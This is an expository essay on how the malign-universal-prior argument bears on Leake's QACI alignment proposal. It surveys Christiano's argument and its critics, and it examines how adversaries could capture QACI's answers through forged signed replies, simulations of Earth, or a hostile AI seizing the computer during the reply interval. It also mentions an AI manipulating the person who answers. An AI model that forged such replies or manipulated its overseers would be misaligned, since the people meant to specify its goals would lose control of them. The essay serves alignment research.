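# The malign universal prior problem in QACI, Tamsin Leake's alignment proposal

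## What does QACI compute, and where does it rely on a prior over worlds?

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval, pronounced "quashy") is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence a goal written entirely in mathematics. The goal is to act as a particular person would advise if that person had received a different message and had time to think before replying. Because a formula cannot refer to a person directly, QACI's formula searches for the person in every world that a computer program could produce, giving more weight to simpler worlds.

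This weighting closely follows the universal prior, a standard object in the theory of prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that agents living inside some of the simple worlds could steer the predictions and decisions people make with such a prior. Mark Xu later expanded this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. "Malign" is the usual word for a prior that is open to this kind of steering.

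### The universal prior

A prior is an assignment of probabilities made before any data come in. Ray Solomonoff's idea, from the 1960s, was to let computer programs play the part of hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains it with coin flips. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, fill its input tape with fair coin flips, and ask how likely its output is to begin with a given string x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each further bit of length halves the chance. The universal prior M(x) is the sum of these chances over the programs whose output begins with x:

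M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p that print x first

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the same definition in current notation. A program is "minimal" if no shorter prefix of it already prints x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program many times with different useless bits added to the end.

The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Suppose the data so far are 0101 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three programs print a string that begins this way.

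| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then only zeros | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then only ones | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 |

The weights add up to 35/1024, and the programs that print 0 next account for 34/1024 of that, so the prediction is 0, with probability 34/35, or about 97%. If a 1 comes next instead, it rules out the five-bit and nine-bit programs, and the ten-bit program has all the remaining weight.

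The universal prior M is attractive because it can learn to predict data from any computable process, even if the user knows nothing else about that process. For any computable process T that might be generating the data, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction, 2^(−length of T's description), of the probability that T gives it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities. The same bound holds for every computable process, so M also gives a fixed share of its weight to a program that computes a whole world with inhabitants.

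Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs keep running without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print x. M also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a string with a short program on one machine may need a long program on another. If a c-bit translator lets the first machine imitate the second, the second machine's weights are at most about 2^c times the first's. This difference can determine the prediction when there is little data, but it becomes negligible with enough data.

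### The file and the reply

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the European alignment research non-profit Orthogonal, proposed QACI. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023), which Leake posted under the name carado, called it the organisation's best candidate for a formal goal. The full mathematics followed the same year in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, where Leake and Julia Persson, a co-worker at Orthogonal, built it up from basic set theory. A companion piece by Leake tells the story behind the formulas as a dialogue between characters from an anime series.

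In rough outline, a computer generates a file of random bits, perhaps several gigabytes long, before anyone launches the AI. A person opens the file and sees only noise, so there is nothing to answer. Had the file held a readable request instead, the same person would have worked on it for about a week and then saved a reply on the computer. The time between file and reply is the "interval", and the request the file never contained is the "counterfactual" question. QACI's formula replaces the file with a fixed request, something like "return a good scoring of actions". The reply should be a formula that scores each action available to the AI from 0 to 1.

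A week is not long for such a task, so the person can reply with a formula that itself refers to QACI. This lets them pass notes to another copy of the interval, in which the same person starts afresh with a new message. Leake imagines large networks of these copies. If a truck hits the person in one copy, later copies can notice the missing answer and work from the remaining ones.

QACI uses an interval from before the AI's launch, and the AI does not write the opening question. Letting the AI ask a living person would be simpler, but Leake argues that a capable AI would then manipulate the person, or the interface, to get whichever answer made its job easiest.

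### Guessing at a value nobody can compute

The AI in this scheme is a program that receives a mathematical expression for the scores, looks for an action with a high expected score, outputs that action and halts. The action might be a Linux command, and Leake expects it to build and start a better AI.

Evaluating the expression would mean computing whole universes from their beginnings. Leake answers that people already make reasonable guesses about such quantities. For example, anyone can guess whether a certain boy in a certain room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle, even though a literal calculation would have to run the history of the universe up to that room. An AI smarter than people should guess at least as well, and it could ask people for help. Leake's earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggested something like logical induction,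 a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted.

The example makes it plausible that useful guesses exist, but accurate guesses will still be bad if the formula's true value is bad. If hostile worlds have a large share of the weight, the guesses of an AI that guesses well will reflect that share, so the weights matter even though no one will ever calculate them.

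### The formula, step by step

Leake and Persson call the whole expression Score. It is a sum in which each term is one complete guess at where the person is and what the reply would have been. A term's weight is the product of the weights of its parts.

1. Pick a world hypothesis α, a starting state with its rules, from which a whole computable world unfolds.
2. Locate the first observation, μ1, in that world. This is a very large file whose job is to single out our world. It might hold an explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.
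3. Locate the question file q somewhere in the future of μ1.
4. Locate the second observation, μ2, also in the future of μ1 and later than q. People make this file after the question file and before the launch, so the two observations bracket the question in time.
5. Replace q with the request for a scoring of actions, padded with zeros to the same length, and let the altered world run on.
6. Locate a reply in the future of the altered world.
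7. Read the reply as mathematics and evaluate it. The evaluation may use α, the observations and the location of the question, and it must yield a scoring function. Replies that make no sense as mathematics drop out.
8. Combine the scoring functions from all the terms, by averaging or by some bargaining rule. Leake and Persson leave this choice open.

Every "locate" in this list is the same operation, blob location. A blob is a long string of bits, stored in the physical world, that marks a place and time. The formula locates a blob by trying pairs of programs. In each pair, a decoder splits a complete world-state into the blob and everything else, and an encoder combines everything else with any string of the same length to build the world-state in which that string replaces the blob. If the world were a grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation made of live and dead cells, the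 decoder might read the cells that form a computer's memory, and the encoder would rewrite them.

A pair counts only if the decoder can read back every string that the encoder might insert. Among these, pairs get more weight when their programs are simple and fast, and also when their altered world-states share most of their past with the original. The second criterion is meant to change a file while leaving the rest of history alone. For each pair, the formula considers the world-states containing the blob and keeps only those with the most weight in time. Leake and Persson intend this to select the nearest ones and exclude an adversary's later copies. The separate searches can also share background information, ξ, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the underlying physics, and the formula penalizes the complexity of ξ only once.

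Nothing in these tests mentions a person or a computer. A pattern of bits in any world will do, if it passes.

Nobody knows in advance what the reply will contain, and a search for any reply would return whichever string is easiest to find. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature, which is a long hash, or digital fingerprint, computed from the reply and the question together. People must have enough computing power to produce the hash, but the AI and the decoders must not, since a decoder that could compute it might manufacture a reply where none exists. The formalisation lists these requirements without naming a function that meets them. One suggestion is to use a hash that needs a quantum computer and confine the AI to ordinary ones.

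For each location of the question, the formula also rescales the weights of the scoring functions so that they add up to 1. This is meant to keep a long, complicated reply from counting against a world in which the question is clearly present. But it also means that if a world passes the tests for the observations and the question, its full weight goes to whatever signed replies it contains, good or bad.

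### The weight on each world

QACI relies most directly on a prior over worlds in the weight on α. Leake and Persson sketch a world as the run of a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer with a tape of cells. They choose a quantum machine because an ordinary one might take exponentially long to compute a world like ours. Each starting tape is a row of 0s and 1s representing a binary number N, and its weight is proportional to 1/(N+1)².

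This weight falls exponentially with the length of the description, as Solomonoff's universal prior, 2^(−ℓ), does. It looks much gentler only because it is written in terms of N. A tape whose last 1 is in cell L has a number N between 2^(L−1) and 2^L − 1. With ten cells, all of them 1, N is 1023 and the weight is proportional to 1/1024², or 4^(−10). Each further cell roughly doubles N and so divides the weight by about 4.

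The factor is 4 rather than 2 partly to keep the total weight finite. None of Solomonoff's minimal programs is the beginning of another, which keeps their total weight at or below 1, but QACI's tapes have no such restriction. There are 2^(L−1) tapes that end in cell L, so with a factor of 2 per cell, every length would receive the same total weight and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With a factor of 4, each length's total is about half that of the previous length.

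The weight depends only on the size of N, so a long tape with a regular pattern gets as little weight as a long random one. Regular worlds still get more total weight because the machine is universal. A short tape can hold instructions for writing the long regular one, and Score adds up the contributions of all the tapes that lead to the same blobs. The choice of machine matters here for the same reason as before.

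### Charges for time

Unlike the plain universal prior, QACI penalizes running time. Under the plain prior, a program that works for 10^100 steps before it prints its first bit has the same weight as a quick one of the same length. In QACI, a world-state that appears after n computing steps has weight proportional to 1/(n+1)². Doubling the time divides the weight by about 4, the same as adding one cell of tape, and 10^100 steps reduce the weight about as much as 332 cells.

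Leake considered halving the weight at every step, but rejected this on the ground that anything exponentially unlikely should count as not existing, which would have included every world-state late in a long history. According to the dialogue, exponents other than 2 would also work, and one simply has to pick something. The resulting penalty is mild and does not exclude worlds with very long histories. It would be hard to exclude them without risking the exclusion of our own world.

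The other departure is that the programs that do the locating are penalized for running time as well as length. In the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson sketch, a program of ℓ bits that produces an object after n steps adds 1/(4^ℓ × (n+1)²) to the object's weight, before a final rescaling. This measure applies to the shared information ξ and to the decoder and encoder. Blob location also divides by the running time of the decoder and encoder. A decoder that finds the question file only after an enormous calculation therefore gets little weight, however short its code. These penalties do not make Score computable, because the formula still ranges over programs that always halt, which no general method can identify, and the reply may itself be an uncomputable formula.

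### The prior in Leake's own writing

Leake's early rough sketch of QACI already weighed worlds by simplicity. Leake wrote that it samples from so many sets of programs that it leaves "a lot of room for demons in the solomonoff prior", and hoped that a better decision theory would deal with them. Leake also thought the system might well go wrong before the demons became a problem, through programs that captured most of the weight in the search for the question and answer.

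Leake's index of posts on QACI, begun in 2023, groups them by theme, including blob location, but its text does not discuss the malign prior. In a later post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake calls malignancy in the prior "a strong crux of the goal-design part of alignment" and looks for a replacement based on what a person believes instead of on sampled programs. Leake describes the post's formulas as mostly pseudomath.

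## Why might agents in other worlds control a universal prior?

Christiano first argued in a 2016 blog post that the inhabitants of simple worlds could steer a universal prior, but he later judged the post unclear. In a 2021 reply to the AI researcher Michael Cohen, he retold the argument in five steps, as a story about our distant descendants.

1. A short program computes a world with simple physics. Over a very long time the world produces intelligent life, which spreads and gains control over much of its surroundings.
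2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is unusually short to write down in some model of computation, perhaps as a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with 22 states. They also study how other civilisations might think, and learn that perhaps one in a million defines simplicity by means of such machines. They conclude that somebody's universal prior may give their world a lot of weight.
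3. A program that computes a world must also contain a rule for reading bits out of it, called an output channel. The inhabitants look for channels that are short to describe and that they can control. A rule might read the highest-energy events in the universe, for example, or the pattern of star-sized clumps of matter.
4. The inhabitants work out where people use the prior to make important decisions, and what data those people will have seen beforehand. They write these data into their channels. Programs that read the channels now predict the data correctly and keep their weight, while most other programs drop out.
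5. When the decision comes, the inhabitants write a false continuation that leads the user to do what they want. They might want the user to run a program that serves their values.

The universal prior is a mathematical object whose value depends on what these programs would print, whether or not anyone runs them. A user who estimates that value by reasoning must therefore estimate what the inhabitants would do. The inhabitants never learn whether their efforts worked. They need a reason to try to influence someone who is only thinking about them, and Christiano expected many people to disagree with the argument at this point.

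Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not rule out step 5, because it limits the total prediction error to roughly the length of the true program in bits, but not when the errors occur. A prediction that gives the truth a one in a thousand chance adds about 10 bits to that total. If the true program is 500 bits long, the theorem allows about 50 such errors. Each error eliminates the programs that made it, but this doesn't help if the user has already launched an AI based on their predictions.

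### Which programs do the inhabitants have to beat?

A program that reaches our data through another civilisation could be shorter than one that computes our world directly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example of how an indirect approach can shorten a program. In the example, a version of the programming language Python requires every letter outside quotation marks to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and use tenfold letters only for the command that runs it.

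The intended program, which computes our world and reads the data where they really occur, has a long reading rule of its own. It has to find one hard drive on one moving planet and turn magnetised spots into bits. Programs that are much shorter exist, but they do not print our data, so they have no weight once the data are in. The inhabitants' programs therefore do not have to be short in absolute terms. They only have to be shorter than other programs that predict the same data. In outline, they lead when

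W + C + log₂ N < P + L

Here W is the number of bits needed to specify the inhabitants' world, C is the number for the channel and the inhabitants' choice to use it, and N is the number of predictions among which they divide their effort equally. P is the number of bits needed to specify our physics, and L is the number for where our data occur. A 10-bit lead gives the inhabitants' programs about 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, or 99.9% of the total.

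Xu made rough guesses at some of these numbers. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the smallest figure because inhabitants of such a world can concentrate on users whose version of the prior gives that world a short description. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box adds 8 bytes, though nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life. A rule such as "read this cell at very long intervals" adds perhaps 2 more. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu thinks 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range.

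Xu compares this with the at least a million bytes of data that the user would have seen before an important decision, and concludes that there is plenty of room for a world with interested inhabitants. This overstates the room, because a far shorter program that specifies our physics and a location might generate all of that data.

The inhabitants also gain by choosing their targets. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. If they ignore the rest, N shrinks by both factors, which saves 20 to 30 bits for the choice of universe and another 10 for the choice of decision.

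If the world and channel take Xu's 16 bytes (128 bits), and a trillion predictions are still worth influencing (another 40 bits), the inhabitants' programs come to 168 bits. The intended program would need about 73 bits just to pick one star out of 10²², so on these figures it would probably be longer. But at the top of Xu's range, the inhabitants' world alone takes 8,000 bits, and the intended program might easily be shorter. The guesses vary too widely to tell which would be shorter.

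Christiano calls the inhabitants' advantage the "anthropic update". *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that the inhabitants can take into account that somebody is feeding the data into this particular prior, while Solomonoff's method cannot do so on its own. The same piece considers a prediction method that would make this update itself. Alien civilisations could respond by building many such predictors and feeding them the same data, so that a predictor would have to account for the possibility that it was one of theirs.

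### Complexity, rivals and cost

One objection is that a malign program must be longer, because it needs extra instructions to switch from predicting correctly to lying. Xu replies that no such instructions exist. The program contains only physics and a starting pattern, and the plan to deceive arises inside the world, as plans do in ours. This reply is correct but incomplete, because the plan still carries a penalty if few civilisations adopt it. If one in a million does, the penalty is equivalent to about 20 extra bits of program length.

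Rival civilisations might also cancel each other out, but Xu thinks one simple world could outweigh all the others in any given version of the prior, because weight falls so steeply with length. Different civilisations would also care about different decisions. Even 100 equally strong rivals could agree that each will act with only a 1% chance, which Xu reckons would give each a hundredth of the resources in expectation. Christiano adds that cancellation would not restore accurate predictions, because if there are so many manipulators that each has little influence, together they already hold most of the weight.

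The inhabitants would have to study a great many other worlds, and they might prefer to use the computing power for something they value at home. Christiano answers that they can commit to the project with a probability of only 1%, which reduces their programs' weight by less than 7 bits. When they have a large lead, losing some weight barely reduces their share. For example, if their programs have 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, halving that weight reduces their share from 99.9% to 99.8%.

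Christiano conceded that some data may be predictable only with an exact simulation of history, which could take an extreme amount of computation. In that case, the true universal prior might be harmless when applied to real data. This would give less protection to an AI that only reasons about the prior, because it could not tell an exact history from a good imitation.

The inhabitants may also be unable to control the simplest channels. A rule that reads one Game of Life cell from the first moment will have output a great deal before anyone is alive to control that cell. A rule could start reading later, but so must the intended program, which has to wait until somebody has built the computer. Specifying a late start need not add much length, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. Other rules read a cell at every tick, too fast for the inhabitants to simulate Earth between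 ticks. Xu suggests that they could compute the whole message in advance and then broadcast it. If physics rules out such fast control, they would use the simplest channel they can control.

### Can the inhabitants know which channel counts?

Cohen argues that the inhabitants cannot carry out step 3. Cohen pictures a machine that computes the world on its work tapes and prints on a separate output tape. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects them, so they cannot find out what it contains by experiment. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, an equally likely machine writes a 0 there.

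Suppose the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce however intelligent they are. Their guess about which part of their world the machine reads can then do no better than the prior's odds.

Cohen also doubted the motive. If the inhabitants believe that someone is running their world for its predictions, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far. Anyone who wants the world to continue should leave everything alone, because a deliberately false prediction would end it.

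Christiano replied that not knowing the output rule counts equally against the intended program. In a Game of Life universe, a file on Earth would be a scattered, moving pattern of cells, and a machine would need many extra instructions to read it. The inhabitants can choose something easier to describe, and they can write to many channels at once. If they guess the code wrong and a machine reads their 1s as 0s, it prints the data reversed and drops out of the prediction, so the mistake does not push the prediction the wrong way. Christiano also rejected the threat of suicide. Users reason about these worlds without running them, and the channels in question have not yet printed anything, just as a camera records nothing before someone builds it.

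Cohen conceded that writing a message somewhere in a world makes that message a little more likely to be output, because the output is likely to be simple relative to the world that produces it. But Cohen also objected that a program without inhabitants could search all worlds for data that feed important decisions and print those data in proportion to their weight. Such a program would benefit from the anthropic update and would never turn against the user. Cohen estimated the bits needed for a program with inhabitants and for one without.

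| What has to happen | Cohen's best guess |
|---|---|
| Inhabitants with goals emerge | 18 bits |
| Output has not begun before they act | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits |
| They decide to deceive at the crucial moment | 5 bits |
| Total for the inhabitants | 96 bits |
| Direct search for important data | 30 bits |

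A gap of 66 bits would leave the inhabitants with about one part in 10²⁰ of the weight. But Cohen's ranges were wide, at 18 to 150 bits for guessing how to control the output and 18 to 100 for the direct search. Christiano thought that any program that searches for important data has a simpler related program that searches for some conspicuous pattern, which inhabitants could produce on purpose. He also noted that the table's 20 bits for the two decisions together amount to one civilisation in a million making the attempt, and called this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible".

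Cohen's point about ignorance does not favour the intended program, because that program's reading rule is just as arbitrary as the inhabitants'. The direct search is the stronger objection, but it depends on a short definition of an important decision. Cohen presumed that such a definition existed but did not know how to write it.

### Programs that would have to predict the prior

In August 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned step 4. The universal prior is uncomputable and the inhabitants live inside computer programs, so they cannot use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who does. At most they can study users of some computable approximation, and this raises two difficulties.

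One obstacle is delay. Suppose the inhabitants simulate a world in which somebody runs the approximation, which in turn runs the inhabitants' own program. Each layer is slower than the one around it. By the time the simulation shows the user reading their output, the inhabitants have already written it and can no longer change it.

The other is efficiency. People with limited time would choose a method that favours fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe before printing anything is very slow. On this view, the inhabitants cannot influence the practical methods, which they can understand, and they cannot understand the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it.

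The best reply to the problem of delay is that prediction does not require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of competence the government will trust without building a copy of it. Chess programs face a similar regress, since each player's choice depends on predicting the other's, yet some play well while treating the moves deep in their search as random.

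Another reply to the efficiency objection is that scientists accept physical theories that would take impossibly long to compute in full, and use shortcuts to work out what follows from them. An AI that reasons this way can give weight to a simple, slow world without running it. QACI's formula likewise makes slow worlds part of the goal, whatever shortcuts the AI uses to estimate that goal.

These replies did not persuade nostalgebraist that the approximation is harmless. Leaving out the very thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing makes a calculation of the forces on the wing badly wrong, and approximations nested inside approximations might fail in the same way. A defender of Christiano's argument proposed modelling the situation with reflective oracles, idealised devices that give programs consistent probabilities for one another's behaviour. A critic objected that the only consistent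 answer might be random, as when both players of rock-paper-scissors choose at random. The defender answered that some situations have few consistent outcomes. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 bits of information. The exchange ended without a mathematical model of the case at issue.

The same discussion raised a doubt about whether inhabitants of other worlds would have a motive to manipulate the prior. If they and the prior's users reason alike, all of them are better off when nobody manipulates anybody, and a civilisation that decides to manipulate can expect others to decide the same. This would remove the problem only if no user is naive, because a user who follows a fixed procedure without asking who might be exploiting it is still worth deceiving.

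### What changed Cole Wyeth's mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a partial change of view. Wyeth had thought that using a universal prior was simply correct reasoning. On that view, if the prior gives serious weight to the possibility that simulators will interfere, people should too, and no attack has taken place.

Wyeth became aware of a mistake in the prior through conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with Sam Eisenstat. People know that whatever is making predictions about the universe must be a physical thing inside it. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume this, so under the prior the data could as easily come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The intended program therefore needs bits to specify a planet with life and a machine that makes predictions. Simulators interested only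 in decision-makers would copy just such places, so their programs need no extra bits for most of this information.

Wyeth compares the resulting inference to a bad argument for God. In that argument, being a thinking being rather than a rock is surprising, so a thinking being who cares about such things probably made the world, and we should find out what He wants.

Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. Suppose the user's world and the simulators' world have the same physics and differ only in how they start. Whether a program describes the user's real planet or a simulated copy, it needs the physics, its world's starting state and a pointer to the planet or the simulation. The two programs could be about equally long, because the simulators and their machines develop from the starting state without further instructions.

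Wei Dai adds that the simulators could run a trillion copies. However, it takes about 40 bits to single out one copy among a trillion, which roughly offsets the gain from running more copies, unless some are much easier to single out than others.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because several conditions would have to hold for it to be. The simulators' world must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly soon, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. The simulators must care a great deal about other universes, have enough computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can barely predict. The user's world must be computable, and the user must be able to reason about the simulators.

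Wyeth thinks that even simulators who meet all these conditions would have only a small advantage, and that they would lose weight over time. A program in which they intervene has to specify when they do it. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as history goes on, and each one that passes normally is evidence against intervention. Wyeth accepts that this decline could take many years, during which fear of the simulators might still affect important decisions. Wei Dai thinks the weight need not fall at all, because simulators could keep abandoning old copies and starting new ones from the latest undisturbed history.

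### What remains in dispute

The dispute over length is about whether specifying the simplest channel that a civilisation can control takes fewer bits than specifying where the real data occur. Nobody has calculated either number, and the published guesses vary by more than the gap they are meant to estimate. Whether any civilisation would make the attempt is a separate question, which Christiano named as the main uncertainty because it depends on whether the inhabitants think their own choices can affect a user's reasoning about them.

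People also disagree about how much the worry depends on the universal prior. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the worry applies even without it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post.

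## How could an adversary capture QACI's answers?

Because QACI's formula looks only for strings of bits, it can find the wrong ones. Leake calls this mislocation and distinguishes two kinds.

A naive mislocation happens by accident, such as when a decoder reads the question file in the positions of atoms in a gas cloud. Replacing that "file" with the request only rearranges the gas, so anything the formula then finds as a reply is arbitrary. Leake hopes that arbitrary scores will average out. If they add about the same total to every action, they do not change the ranking, and even a small share of genuine replies can decide which action ranks first.

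In an adversarial mislocation, the formula finds a blob that some agent planted for it to find. The agent chooses the direction of these errors, so they do not average out. Suppose the formula averages the scores, and genuine replies give 0.9 to a good action and 0 to a hostile one, while the adversary's replies give 0 to the good action and 1 to the hostile one. If the adversary has 40% of the weight, the good action wins by 0.54 to 0.40, but at 70% the hostile action wins by 0.70 to 0.27. Leake expects such blobs to come mostly from alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, including AIs that QACI itself might produce.

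The formulas suggest a further division, which Leake does not make, between two kinds of attack. An adversary can forge blobs inside the right world, the one that contains the real question file. Alternatively, the inhabitants of a simpler world can simulate Earth, so that the formula locates everything it searches for in the wrong world. QACI's guards mostly target forgery.

### Forged replies in the right world

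In the altered world, the person receives the request and replies after a week. Long afterwards, somebody might launch a hostile AI that knows the published formula. The AI could fill the space it controls with its own replies, each containing a scoring function that serves its goals.

The main guard against capture is the rule that keeps only the nearest matching world-states for each pair of decoder and encoder. But the formula searches separately for every possible reply, so the rule only filters appearances of the same string. The person's early reply therefore does not exclude a later reply with different text.

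A later reply gets less weight, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the time since the question. A reply written after a million years comes about 52 million times as late as one written after a week, so it has about 3 × 10¹⁵ times less weight. A forger could make up for this by storing the reply somewhere easier to describe. Each bit saved in the decoder and encoder multiplies the weight by about 4, so saving 26 bits would be enough. The shared information ξ makes this harder. If ξ already describes how to read the person's laptop, the decoder for the genuine reply needs few further bits, and the forger may not be able to save 26.

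Forgers could also use the laptop itself. The formula counts each string once per pair, but adding a meaningless digit to a reply makes it a new string. An AI that stored 3 × 10¹⁵ variants of its reply in the same place, one after another, would recover roughly what it lost by being late.

### Signatures, observations and running time

Every reply must carry a signature, whose length Leake and Persson provisionally set at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. Signing requires no secret key, so anyone who knows the hash function and has enough computing power can sign any reply, including a later civilisation with better computers.

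Leake's dialogue suggests including information closely tied to our world in the hash. The published formula instead uses the request, which any reader of the formula could reproduce.

It may also be hard to find a hash that takes too much computation for the decoders but not for people, as Leake and Persson require. A decoder needs enough computation to split the state of an entire universe into a blob and everything else, while people must finish the hash within the interval on a machine that is a tiny part of that universe. A hash that needs a quantum computer might work for people but not for the decoders, because the decoders are ordinary deterministic programs and might need exponentially more steps to compute it.

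The two observations are fixed files, so a later AI could copy them along with the question file and lay out all three in the right order. Closeness in time works better here, because these strings never vary and the originals come first. But the formula compares originals and copies only when the same decoder reads both. If the AI writes its copies in a simpler format, a different and possibly shorter decoder finds them, and the formula adds their weight to the total.

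The published formula also sets no deadline for the reply. Leake's dialogue proposes locating the AI as well and requiring it to come after the person's answer, so that anything this AI forged would be too late. Leake and Persson considered locating the AI's code or its action, but were not convinced that this would help much with the failures that concerned them. A deadline would not exclude forgeries by older alien civilisations or by another AI launched earlier. A forger could also meet the deadline by planting a copy of QACI's AI after the forged reply.

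The penalty on a decoder's running time applies only to reading the blob, not to the effort of writing it. A civilisation can therefore work for a billion years on a forgery that a decoder reads almost at once. The genuine file may take longer to read, because its decoder has to find one storage device on a moving planet.

### Blobs from many worlds

Leake leaves open whether quantum physics makes forgery easier still. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. Aliens could toss a quantum coin for each bit of a long file and store the results where a short program can read them. They would not need to know anything about Earth, because every string of that length, including QACI's question file, would appear in some branch.

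In another branch, the coins would happen to spell out a readable request to score actions. The aliens could decide in advance to answer any such request with their own signed reply. The formula would then find a question, a way of replacing it and an answer.

A branch like this has very little weight. For an n-bit file, each possible string gets only 2^(−n) of the aliens' total weight, and n is about 8 billion for a one-gigabyte file. But the real question file is random too. If its bits came from quantum events, its branch has only 2^(−n) of the weight Earth had before the draw. In that case, the real file may have no advantage over the forged one.

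The observations are better protected because much of an encyclopedia's text follows from grammar and facts about the world. Coin tosses are therefore much less likely to produce that text than a planet like Earth is. Aliens could narrow this gap by simulating the histories of planets, including chance events, instead of tossing a coin for every bit.

Leake suggests it might help to make the observation a function that fetches information, perhaps from the internet, whenever the AI consults it, instead of a fixed file. A forger would then have to match whatever the AI might look up. But Leake thinks the security risks of connecting the AI to the internet probably rule this out.

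The physics that Leake and Persson sketch has a more basic gap. Their formula for how far a world-state B is in the future of a world-state A doesn't require B's history to pass through A. It multiplies the weight for reaching A from the beginning of the world by the weight for reaching B from the beginning after more steps.

This makes no difference in a world with a single history, where everything later than A is in A's future. But in a branching world, A and B can be in different branches, so a reply forged in a branch where the request never arrived could count as an answer to it. Calculating B's weight from A instead of from the beginning would fix this. Leake says in the dialogue that the current versions of these definitions do not inspire strong confidence.

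### A hostile AI inside the interval

The most direct forgery could happen during the week the person has to reply. Given such an extraordinary request, the person may turn to the most capable AI available for help, or someone elsewhere may happen to launch a hostile AI that week. If either AI takes control of the computer, it can write its own reply where the person would have written theirs.

None of the guards against distant forgers helps much here. The AI's reply is close in time, the same decoder reads it, and the computer can presumably produce the signature, since the person needed the computer to sign their own reply. If the AI replies on day five and the person would have replied on day seven, the time weight favours the AI's reply by a factor of (7/5)², or about 2. A rule that the answer must precede QACI's own AI would not exclude this reply either.

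Leake's plan to use large networks of intervals increases the risk of such a takeover. If each copy of the interval independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being taken over, a network of a million copies would have a 63% chance of at least one takeover. Later copies can notice a missing answer and work around it, but a capable AI would write an answer that looked sound. The dialogue lists resistance to such launches among QACI's unsolved problems.

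### A simulated Earth in a simpler world

Simulation is the form of capture closest to Christiano's argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes four programs that could predict what a person will type next by simulating, respectively, the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, and a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. QACI is meant to find the third program. The fourth could have a shorter starting tape if the other universe is simpler than ours.

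The simulators would not have to forge any of the three files, because they could let Earth's history run normally and the observations and the question file would appear where they should. They would intervene only if the question file contained a readable request instead of noise, replacing the person's reply with their own signed one. The observations can't be used to detect this, because people make both of them in the history where the question file still contains noise.

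Leake and Persson mention "hijacked sims" in passing but do not estimate their weight. The weights on tape and time allow a rough illustration. Suppose the simulators' world needs a starting tape 30 cells shorter than ours, which gives it about 4³⁰, or 10¹⁸, times as much weight. Suppose their world also takes s times as many computing steps to reach the same events on its simulated Earth. The formula locates three blobs before it looks for a reply, and the weight of each falls by about s². The simulators' advantage is then 4³⁰ / s⁶.

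| Steps compared with our world (s) | Gain from the shorter tape | Effect of the time penalty | Simulators' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10¹⁸ | × 10⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | none | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹⁸ | ÷ 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | ÷ 10¹⁸ | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁸ | ÷ 10²⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

With one time penalty per blob, the gain from the tape disappears at s = 1,024, but the sketched formula penalizes time more often. Its search for the question and the second observation penalizes the time up to the first observation again, which adds a factor of s⁴. Its test for shared pasts adds roughly another s⁴ for each of the three blobs. The total penalty is then s²², and the simulators lose their advantage at s ≈ 7.

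A heavier time penalty protects QACI only if the simulation takes longer to compute than the real history, and it may take less time. The hypothesis for our own world has to compute every galaxy from the beginning of the universe, while simulators could compute one planet in detail and approximate the rest. If their own history before the simulation is also short, the total could be smaller than ours. In that case s is below 1, and the time penalty increases the simulators' advantage.

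*To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that even a very large superintelligence could never compute a universe from its first moment. The post recommends formalisms that can start from a limited patch of space and time, and calls Leake's plan for finding the right patch a first step that underestimates some problems. Simulators could also start from a limited patch, but QACI's hypothesis for our own world can't, because the formula runs every world from its starting state.

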